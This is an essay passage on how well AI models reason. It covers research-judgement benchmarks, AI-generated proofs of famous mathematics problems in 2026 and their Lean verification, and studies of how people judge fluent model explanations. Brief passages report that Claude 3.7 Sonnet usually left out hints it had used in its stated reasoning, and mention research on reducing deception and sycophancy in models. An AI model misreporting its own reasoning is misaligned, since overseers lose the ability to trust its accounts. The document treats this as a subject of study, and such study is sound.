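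Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a narrower skill. To test judgement separately from programming, they had each model or human expert choose the experiments and interpret the results, while the same AI agent wrote the code for all of them. The eight tasks came from AI research, such as choosing training data, and each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one GPU. At least two of the 24 human experts tried each task, and the best of their attempts became the standard.

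The measure is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, so it needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert, at about one thirtieth of the cost. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but entirely above 1. Because the same agent wrote the code for everyone, Opus 5.5 is a counterexample to the claim that models lack judgement about research.

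However, the tasks suit models. As Jaffe and Sherburn say, they chose tasks with easily checked results and quick feedback, and the problem was fixed in advance. The tasks were similarly suitable in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), in which Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each kind of behaviour had a measurable score, so the agents could tell whether a method worked. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

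Models have therefore done best where feedback is quick and clear, which is roughly what Kahneman and Klein say human intuition requires. Reinforcement learning also depends on such feedback. But models did badly on Epoch AI's test even though it gave them a clear score to aim at, and Hall and Myers's models produced very good research designs without getting feedback on them. Results also seem to depend on how new the idea has to be, and the tests used different models.

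Fewer tests measure whether models can explain things at the right level, though ordinary office work requires a similar skill. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) set models tasks that Epoch's staff do, such as planning research projects, and the best two scored 65 per cent on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, but someone who misjudges what a listener wants will also tend to explain the wrong things.

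### Does discovery need a community?

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thinks that better feedback won't solve the problem. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he grants that computers can make discoveries in closed domains, such as chess, mathematical problems and protein folding, where people already agree on the objects and rules. But scientists often have to decide what counts as data. In the 1980s a program called BACON supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but people had given it data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to separate the data from the noise.

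According to Collins, people learn to make such decisions by joining a group. He thinks intelligence, like the English language, belongs to groups rather than to individual brains. A person absorbs a group's knowledge as a thermometer takes on the temperature of its surroundings. When scientists encounter something unexpected, they work out new language for it together. A model that has only learned from their past writing can't take part in this, so it can't do frontier science.

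Some of the evidence fits his view. In one version of Zhong and colleagues' experiment, the agents could read one another's earlier proposals, but this hardly brought their ideas closer to those of the human community. The researchers who scored proposals for *TASTE* agreed much more with people outside their own pair once they had discussed the proposals and felt sure of their views. This can't just be because they persuaded each other, since the people they agreed with hadn't taken part in the discussion.

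Other evidence counts against him. Finding a natural experiment means deciding what would count as evidence for a causal claim, and recent models did this better than Snyder's published papers, though the models only had to propose the studies, not collect the data. Zimmerman and colleagues showed that models can follow the rules of a newly invented language, so inventing new words isn't much of an obstacle either. Getting a community to adopt a new word is harder, but that also depends on whether its members are willing to listen.

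Collins's argument also depends on what we mean by a discovery. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and hardly anyone noticed their importance until 1900. If a discovery requires a community to accept it, Mendel's wasn't complete until after his death. Most people would say he made it in the 1860s, and a model could make a discovery in the same sense. Collins also doesn't show that a model could never join a community. An agent can already read new papers and discuss them with colleagues. Collins himself answers "Not yet" to the question of whether machines can mimic human intelligence.

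### Experts' own shortcuts

Comparisons with experts can make people look more rational than they are. In a 2008 study, Merim Bilalić and colleagues gave strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate, a well-known one in five moves and a less familiar one in three. Players who found the familiar solution tended to miss the shorter one. They said they were looking for something better, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the familiar solution. The same recognition of familiar patterns that makes experts good at chess had narrowed their search without their knowing it.

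People can also be wrong about where an idea came from. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both at once, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and brushed against a cord so that it swung. Many then solved the problem within a minute, but few mentioned the hint. One participant, a psychology professor, said the idea had come from an image of monkeys swinging through trees.

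Claude 3.7 Sonnet also usually left out the hints it had used, so the ability to explain one's own thinking accurately doesn't reliably distinguish people from models. A more informative test for both is to change something about the problem and ask them to predict what will happen.

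## What do the mathematical proofs found by AI in 2026 show?

Open problems in mathematics are a useful test of reasoning because the training text can't contain a solution that nobody has found, and a computer can check whether a proof is right. AI systems solved several famous open problems between May and November 2026. Four are especially informative because people helped with them to very different degrees and understand some of the proofs much better than others.

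### Four problems

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős studied how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and two equilateral triangles with a common side give five. For large n, Erdős found that a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that the largest possible number is n to the power 1 + e, where e shrinks towards 0 as n grows. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ above 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n¹⁺ᵟ pairs. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes Noga Alon of Princeton, who called Erdős's question "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry.

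The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. We get n variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to find values that meet every condition, or show that there are none. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Better methods had reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ, and according to the hypothesis, growth of this kind (2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above 0) is unavoidable. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation by its AI, with a machine-checked proof, and people posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. (P versus NP remains open, because the new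 running time may still grow faster than any polynomial.)

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns networks in which every point needs one of k colours. Each link has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find, because one point's colour determines its neighbours' colours, and so on through the network. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard once a few rules conflict. Under his conjecture, unless P = NP, no efficient method can distinguish, with enough colours, a network where some colouring obeys 99 per cent of the rules from one where no colouring obeys even 1 per cent.

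OpenAI released an AI proof of this conjecture on 6 October. The proof settles how well efficient methods can do on many other problems. For example, a method from the 1990s can split a network into two groups so that the number of links between them is guaranteed to be at least about 87.8 per cent of the maximum possible. We now know that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

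The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s. According to the hypothesis, ζ(s) is zero only at the negative even numbers and at points whose real part is ½. This is equivalent to a claim about how regularly the primes are spread. A standard formula estimates 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498, so the error is 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million must be below about 550, and in general it grows only a little faster than the square root of the number we count up to. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, along with a proof of a more general version.

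### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. He published no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The people who develop Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the library states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept it. The third check matters because code can appear to prove a theorem if someone has changed a definition along the way.

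*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes separate checks that Rubinstein ran at the University of Waterloo. The results depend on nearly 1.5 million definitions and lemmas, but on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein also checked a shortened version of the proof, which appeared on 25 November.

A check in Lean applies only to the Lean code. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined OpenAI's September result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof published with it. The theorem is still true, but the paper's argument is not the one the computer checked. This is a little like a chain of thought that doesn't describe how the model got its answer.

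### Could the models have remembered the proofs?

Memory explains some apparent breakthroughs. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a database of Erdős's questions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database, pointed out that GPT-5 had found solutions that were already published.

That can't be what happened with the four problems above, which many experts had tried to solve. The literature on 3-SAT was even misleading, because many papers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes a more controlled test of recall. For the second batch of the First Proof project, mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they had found but never put online. Experts refereed answers from four AI systems that used models available to the public in May 2026. Seven of the ten problems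 received at least one answer that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. This scoring is generous because only one of the four systems had to succeed, but no system could have remembered the solutions.

Models do recall the ingredients of their proofs. In *Mathematics and AI*, Goldberg (2026) thinks a key part of their success is that they have absorbed all past work in mathematics, which no person can do. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao wrote that the Riemann proof seemed, at first glance, to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program (a web of links between number theory and other fields). Particular people's ideas have also been important. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, Guillen (2026) notes that when Tristan Buckmaster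 and Alpöge announced an AI-assisted result on fluids in September, Buckmaster gave much of the credit to ideas of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

People also build proofs from earlier results. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem using a link to elliptic curves that Kenneth Ribet had established. If Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" includes combining thousands of known results into a proof that no one had been able to find since 1859, it is not very different from reasoning.

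### Search, and what steers it

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. He pictures all the arguments that start from the axioms as branches of an enormous tree, and proving a theorem means finding a branch that leads to it. Zador thinks that in mathematics the search has to be wide as well as deep, and that only an AI trained on the literature of every field can do it.

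A blind search would fail, though, because there are far too many possible arguments, just as there are too many conversations for Block's machine to store. Lean can't guide the search either, because it only checks whether each step is valid, and endless valid steps have nothing to do with the problem. Deep Blue had a formula for scoring positions, which its programmers had worked on with the help of grandmasters. Nobody had such a formula for the Riemann hypothesis, so the judgement about which steps were worth taking must have come from Claude, Alpöge or both.

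Alpöge contributed. Torres summarises a Quanta Magazine report that describes months of repeated, expert-guided work, and Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But human guidance can't explain all the results. Nobody guided the model that found Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT, and most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Goldberg reports that a model can now solve some problems, including a few that Goldberg had failed to solve, from one prompt that asks it to keep trying, check its results and produce a Lean certificate.

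"Search with checking" therefore describes what these systems do without explaining why it works. The models might guide the search with general concepts, or with a very large number of learned associations between kinds of problem and kinds of technique. It would help to know how often the search fails, because a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs far less judgement than one that succeeds half the time. Tao complains that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and that they often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used.

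Mathematicians had often remarked that AI proofs range over more areas than human ones, and Zador tried to measure this with Claude's help. He compared five proofs that exist in Lean. AI produced the Riemann proof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and humans produced the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. He divided mathematics into 35 fields by clustering about 30,000 highly cited papers, then assigned each Lean file to a field based on its name and the names of the results inside it. The Riemann proof scored highest on both of his measures. Its steps covered 12 fields, adjusted for how evenly they were spread, and in 29 per cent of cases where one step used another, the two steps belonged to different fields.

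Zador warns that he isn't a mathematician, that software did the sorting, and that the sorting was rougher for Fermat and Navier–Stokes. Five proofs is also a very small sample, and a proof with 17 million lines has more chances to touch on other fields than a short one. The finding that 29 per cent of links cross between fields is less striking than it sounds, because about 92 per cent would cross if the steps were spread evenly over 12 fields and linked at random. Most steps evidently rely on others in the same field, as we would expect of a proof with coherent parts. More importantly, the map shows which fields the steps belong to but not how Claude found them. Either a wide search or the deliberate use of one field's ideas to solve a problem in another could have produced this pattern.

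### New ideas

The unit distance result is a counterexample, as is the one that Claude Fable found to the Jacobian conjecture in July, but the Unique Games and Riemann proofs are not. If models could only search with familiar techniques, we might expect them to be best at counterexamples, where one well-chosen object can settle the question. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis that djbinder published in December, covers many more open problems and ranks them by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

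That is good evidence against the idea that AI is mainly good at counterexamples, though the number of mentions measures a problem's fame better than its difficulty. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, had already rejected the idea in August. He also argued that models couldn't yet be better than all people at all of mathematics, because models that good would, at their speed, have produced far more results. He expected this to change quickly, and OpenAI's 377 results followed two months later.

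Moshkovitz's remark about the Unique Games proof is more direct evidence of a new idea, since it comes from someone who knew what people had already tried. People found simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result within days, which they could hardly have done if the original were only a huge collection of special cases. It must have contained an idea that they could extract. Luck is an unconvincing explanation for AI systems settling two of the central questions of complexity theory in the same month, although a long search can turn up a good idea by chance.

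The Riemann proof is more famous, but we learn less from it about new ideas. Zador reports that Tao said in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. In August, Claude produced a related result while attempting to prove the hypothesis, and Scientific American called the hypothesis itself "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". In October, five weeks before the proof, Tao said on a podcast that the hypothesis was still beyond AI, and predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

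The October forecast was badly wrong about the timing, but Tao may have been partly right in March. As far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof needed no new type of mathematics, but Zador's map at least fits the idea of a new connection. Alpöge thinks people still lack the right concepts for the subject, and said that "any real difficulty is an indication our setup is just dumb at the moment". Until people understand the proof better, nobody can say whether models are better at conceptual work than Tao believed or this problem required less of it than everyone assumed.

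### Generating proofs and digesting them

In his essay, based on a July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao asks what mathematicians want from AI, not what it can do. If they only wanted as many solutions as possible, they would get many wrong ones, so someone has to verify the proofs. Someone also has to explain them clearly, and other mathematicians then have to digest and accept each result. Finally, the important results have to enter the textbooks, each with what Tao calls its "right proof rather than its first proof".

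AI has made it much faster to generate and verify proofs, but acceptance by other mathematicians is slow, and Tao argues that authors can't speed it up with better tools alone. Polished AI writing can even hinder acceptance, because it may make the routine and difficult steps look equally easy. Human authors tend to reveal the hard parts of a proof, perhaps through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. Tao's rule of thumb is that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would call a proof that no human can explain "incomplete", even if a computer has verified it.

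Understanding AI reported that Tao said in the lecture that mathematicians were "very, very close" to having a major proved and verified result that no human could explain. The Riemann proof appeared four months later. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who works with Lean, as saying "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a guide to the proof in the style of classical number theory. The second version is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove.

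In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is a valid deduction that a machine can check without understanding it. An intelligible proof contains ideas that people can grasp, share and use elsewhere. Logical proofs have usually been intelligible too, because no mathematician could produce an enormously complicated deduction without first seeing some of the ideas behind it. AI can now produce a logical proof that is not intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede accept that a Lean proof gives certainty, but they say that a real solution must also be intelligible, and that OpenAI had given mathematicians an answer about Navier–Stokes rather than a solution.

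On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. People could read it, but it was wrong. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 false statements and a crucial step that was equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

In September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that models can solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and fear that mass-produced answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. Understanding AI retells an episode from the career of the mathematician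 William Thurston that shows how this might happen. Thurston quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers) but was much less successful at communicating the ideas behind them. Other mathematicians left the subject, and it died out.

Understanding matters for practical reasons too. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people can't simply ask mathematicians or machines for the answers they need, because without understanding they don't know what to ask. This seems right to me in general, but a correct answer can be useful by itself. For instance, mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of them now hold, whether or not anyone can explain why the hypothesis is true.

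### Replies to the medallists

Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees with much of the declaration, including that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. But he denies that all mathematicians value understanding above solutions. Some want to understand things mainly so that they can solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell them that their temperament is wrong. This is a fair correction to the declaration, although these mathematicians still need understanding as a means to solutions.

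Two more replies appeared in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen therefore sees machine proofs as another tool for mathematicians. The comparison is imperfect, because different people understand different parts of the classification, whereas nobody yet understands the central argument of the Riemann proof. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but says universities have long rewarded output instead. Doğan also asks why anyone should assume that AI will become very good at proofs but stay bad at the rest of mathematics.

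There is already some evidence that AI is helping people understand the Riemann proof, which it helped to create. According to McBurnett, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines, roughly 58 times fewer than the original, and added a reading guide. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that lists the steps still taken on trust.

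Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto imagines a library with a proof of every theorem and guides who can explain each one. He thinks mathematicians would be delighted and would immediately start asking questions until they understood the answers. This is a response to the fear that mathematicians would have nothing left to do, but it assumes very good guides. Tao finds that current models often dwell on trivial points and rush through or even obscure the new and interesting parts of an argument.

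### Whose understanding?

None of this shows whether the system that found a proof understands it, which is a separate question from whether any person does. When Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, experts needed several years to work through it, but nobody concluded that Perelman didn't understand it. Conversely, in 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, by mechanically combining equations until it reached the goal. People could follow the proof and later simplified it, but hardly anyone would say that EQP understood anything.

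De Toffoli and Duede's argument is about what people need from a proof, so it doesn't settle the second claim. They may be right that no human could have produced such a long deduction without grasping its main ideas, but a model could have done so either by grasping some of them too or by finding a way to do without them. The simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result don't settle it either, because they show only that people found an idea in the proof, not that the model had used it as an idea.

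The evidence on whether the models know which steps of a proof matter is mixed. A model that rushes past the most important step when explaining a proof may not know that the step is important, or may just be bad at judging what readers need. Claude's part in shortening the Riemann proof suggests some ability to tell which parts of an argument are essential, but some of the reduction could have come from removing repetition, and people directed the work.

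What-if questions would be a better test. A good one is where Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis fails when applied to a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described in 1936. Their function has much the same symmetry as ζ(s) but also has zeros away from the line where ζ's lie, so any correct proof of the hypothesis must fail for it at some step. Textbooks give the general reason, which is that ζ(s) can be written as a product over the prime numbers and the other function can't. But they predate Alpöge's proof, so they don't identify the step where it fails. Someone who understood the proof could point to the lemma that fails and explain whether a weaker version would still hold. If Claude could do that reliably, for this function and for others that nobody has written about, it would be much stronger evidence of understanding than the proof itself.

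## How do people judge the ability of a system that writes fluently?

Hardly anyone can test whether Claude understands its proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Most people judge a model by its answers to their own questions, and when they don't know the subject, they can mainly judge how well the model writes.

### Why fluency is good evidence about people

When someone explains clearly why a repair worked, we assume they understand the machine, and we are usually right. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely people are to explain a subject well if they understand it than if they don't. Suppose 95 per cent of people who understand a tax rule can explain it clearly, and 10 per cent of those who don't can give an explanation that sounds just as clear. If we initially think a stranger has a 50 per cent chance of understanding the rule, a clear explanation should raise that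 to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90 per cent.

Suppose a language model explains its answer clearly 99 per cent of the time when the answer is right and 97 per cent of the time when it is wrong. By the same calculation, the chance that a clearly explained answer is right is 0.99/(0.99 + 0.97), or 50.5 per cent, so a clear explanation is almost no evidence that the answer is right.

These numbers are invented, but there is some reason to expect a pattern like this. Chacón Sartori borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are simple and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. He argues that developers train models to write text that people find compelling, which favours lovely explanations. His argument applies better to training on human ratings than to reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

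### ELIZA

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, a clever choice because therapists can ask about anything without seeming ignorant. The program searched each sentence for keywords and rearranged the words by fixed rules. For example, it could turn "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" by swapping the pronouns and adding a stock opening. If it found no keyword, it might print "Please go on".

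People's reactions to his program ELIZA disturbed Weizenbaum. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, exchanged a few sentences with it and then asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists thought that similar programs might soon treat patients. The tendency to read understanding into a program's output is now known as the ELIZA effect. The secretary's request is weaker evidence of this effect than its fame suggests, because people also want privacy when they write in a diary, which they don't think understands them.

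Few people would now argue that ELIZA was very capable. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) surveyed experts about signs of consciousness in language models and chickens, but the researchers filled in ELIZA's answers themselves because they considered those answers uncontroversial.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks people make a similar mistake with chatbots. Toohey (2026) summarises his argument in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*. If a model writes a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, nobody thinks it has created two conscious people. Chiang says that if the characters are instead "a helpful AI chatbot" and a user, and a real person types the user's lines, the chatbot is still as fictional as Caesar.

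This is a good reason not to take a chatbot's remarks about its feelings at face value. It is a much weaker reason to doubt claims about its reasoning. A fictional Caesar feels nothing when he is stabbed, but if he correctly multiplies 17 by 24, the model that wrote his lines must have recalled the answer or worked it out.

### Longer explanations and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation for each question, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

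Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one only about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time. So those probabilities contained useful information about the models' reliability that the written explanations didn't convey.

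A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind only stated the answer and how sure the model was. People trusted the answers more when the explanations were longer. The extra words couldn't have made the answers more accurate, because the model chose its answer before it wrote the explanation. Long explanations didn't help people spot mistakes either. Participants ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with none.

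Participants were also overconfident about the multiple-choice answers, but part of this may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They included many that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. Someone who expected a model to be as accurate as usual would have seemed overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length, because the researchers balanced the explanation styles across the questions.

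People trusted an explanation less when it began with "I am not sure", and when this wording matched the model's own probabilities, their confidence followed its accuracy more closely. But their answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They mostly lacked the knowledge to correct the model, and when they overruled it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions.

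### From one answer to the next

People also use a model's answer to one question to guess how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked participants how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task.

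For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. When their estimates did change, the changes were fairly predictable and would have made sense if a person had been answering. For example, a wrong answer to a chemistry question lowered people's expectations for a question about metabolism, while an answer about a television sitcom didn't change their expectations about arithmetic.

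Models' abilities don't always go together the way people's do. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 correctly answered that David Hume based morality on sympathy, but it answered incorrectly when asked which of two people had done something clearly wrong, one who stabbed someone or one who took away his son's games for skipping school. The correct answer about Hume had made participants more confident that the model would get the second question right.

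A more capable model can be worse in practice if it gives people the wrong idea of what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. Users of the first model soon learn to ask it only for arithmetic. Users of the second may assume it can do all of mathematics, and so get wrong answers about single-variable calculus.

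To test real models, the researchers used this score:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the probability people assign to the answer being right, and α is how much a wrong answer matters compared with a right one. Someone who gains 1 from a right answer and loses α from a wrong one should use the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50 per cent when α is 1, and 99 per cent when α is 99.

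Vafa and colleagues averaged the scores and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50 per cent threshold, with 0.569, but lowest at the 99 per cent threshold, with 0.379. Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.392 at the 99 per cent threshold. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

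The evidence for this is fairly thin, because the difference is small, it rests on 500 pairs of questions, and the values of b came from a program trained to predict people's judgements, not from people directly. When α is 99, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about questions that the model gets wrong. The results therefore imply that, on those questions, people would put the chance of a right answer at a little over 60 per cent, whichever model was answering. A safer conclusion is that people were about as bad at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes as they were at anticipating the mistakes of much weaker models.

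### What surveys ask

Estimates of how many people overrate models depend heavily on the question asked. In 2023 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100 (clearly some), and about two thirds gave a rating above 1. In a Sentience Institute survey of Americans that same year, about a fifth said that some existing robots or AIs were sentient. The first figure is so much higher partly because it includes everyone who wasn't completely certain that ChatGPT had no experience, and that uncertainty is reasonable.

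In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and the public gave similar forecasts of the chance that AI systems will have subjective experience by 2100 and later. These forecasts don't show what people think of the chatbots they use now, and none of the questions is about reasoning.

The public can also be more sceptical than specialists. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners, using a five-point scale of agreement. Among the public, 74 per cent felt strongly that AI cannot be creative, compared with 32 per cent of the practitioners. Respondents came from university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and most lived in Europe, so the figures don't represent any country's population.

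It also isn't clear that the 74 per cent were underrating AI. Loakman and Lin note that people often connect creativity with intention and bodily experience, while practitioners may count any new idea as creative. Someone who thinks creativity requires intention could accept that OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture contains a new construction and still deny that the model was creative. The responses are from 2025, before that proof existed.

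### Too little credit

People who call a model "autocomplete" are roughly right about how it produces text, but they shouldn't conclude that it can't do a task without testing it on that task. Experts can underestimate models too, as Tao did in an October forecast about the Riemann hypothesis.

One reason people underrate models is that they generalise from a few answers, which also leads them to overrate models. Vafa and colleagues' program predicted that people would change their minds 46 per cent of the time after seeing a wrong answer, but only 32 per cent after a right one. In one example, a wrong answer to a simple question about colours was likely to change people's expectations about a hard chemistry question, but a right answer was not. Giving more weight to wrong answers is sensible when we judge a person, because someone who can't do easy questions usually can't do hard ones. But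 when many people saw ChatGPT miscount the letters in "strawberry" in 2024, the mistake was a poor guide to whether it could write a program, because models read tokens instead of letters, which makes spelling unusually difficult.

Older research on simpler software found a similar reaction. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose between a statistical formula and a human forecaster, and paid them a bonus for accurate forecasts. People who had seen the formula make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human, and they lost money as a result.

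People may also mark down work just because of where it came from. Loakman and Lin cite research in which people rated the same kind of content lower when they believed AI had made it. If the content is equally good, this is a bias against AI. But people also value handmade things for the effort behind them, and a lower rating for that reason doesn't mean they have misjudged what machines can do.

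A 2024 medical trial suggests how much help doctors could miss by underrating a language model. Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases and gave half the doctors access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent when the researchers wrote the prompts, so it could have helped the doctors much more than it did. Some may have distrusted its answers and others may have asked poor questions, but the trial can't separate these explanations. Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's work, such as deciding what to ask the patient.

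Figures like these are rare because researchers who study trust usually look for people who believe wrong answers. People who never asked a model for help it could have given are harder to notice.

### What to call a program

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", the habit of naming parts of a program after the abilities their author hoped they had. In a passage that Quanta Magazine reprints, he says that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and may mislead himself most of all. He advised calling it G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

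McDermott's advice also applies to modern terms such as "reasoning model" and "thinking", which Kambhampati objects to as a description of chains of thought. But McDermott was proposing a test that a program might pass, so giving a program a neutral name doesn't show that it lacks the ability. "Autocomplete" isn't neutral either, because it suggests a phone that finishes short messages. Someone who uses it for a model that proves theorems should also have to show that the name fits.

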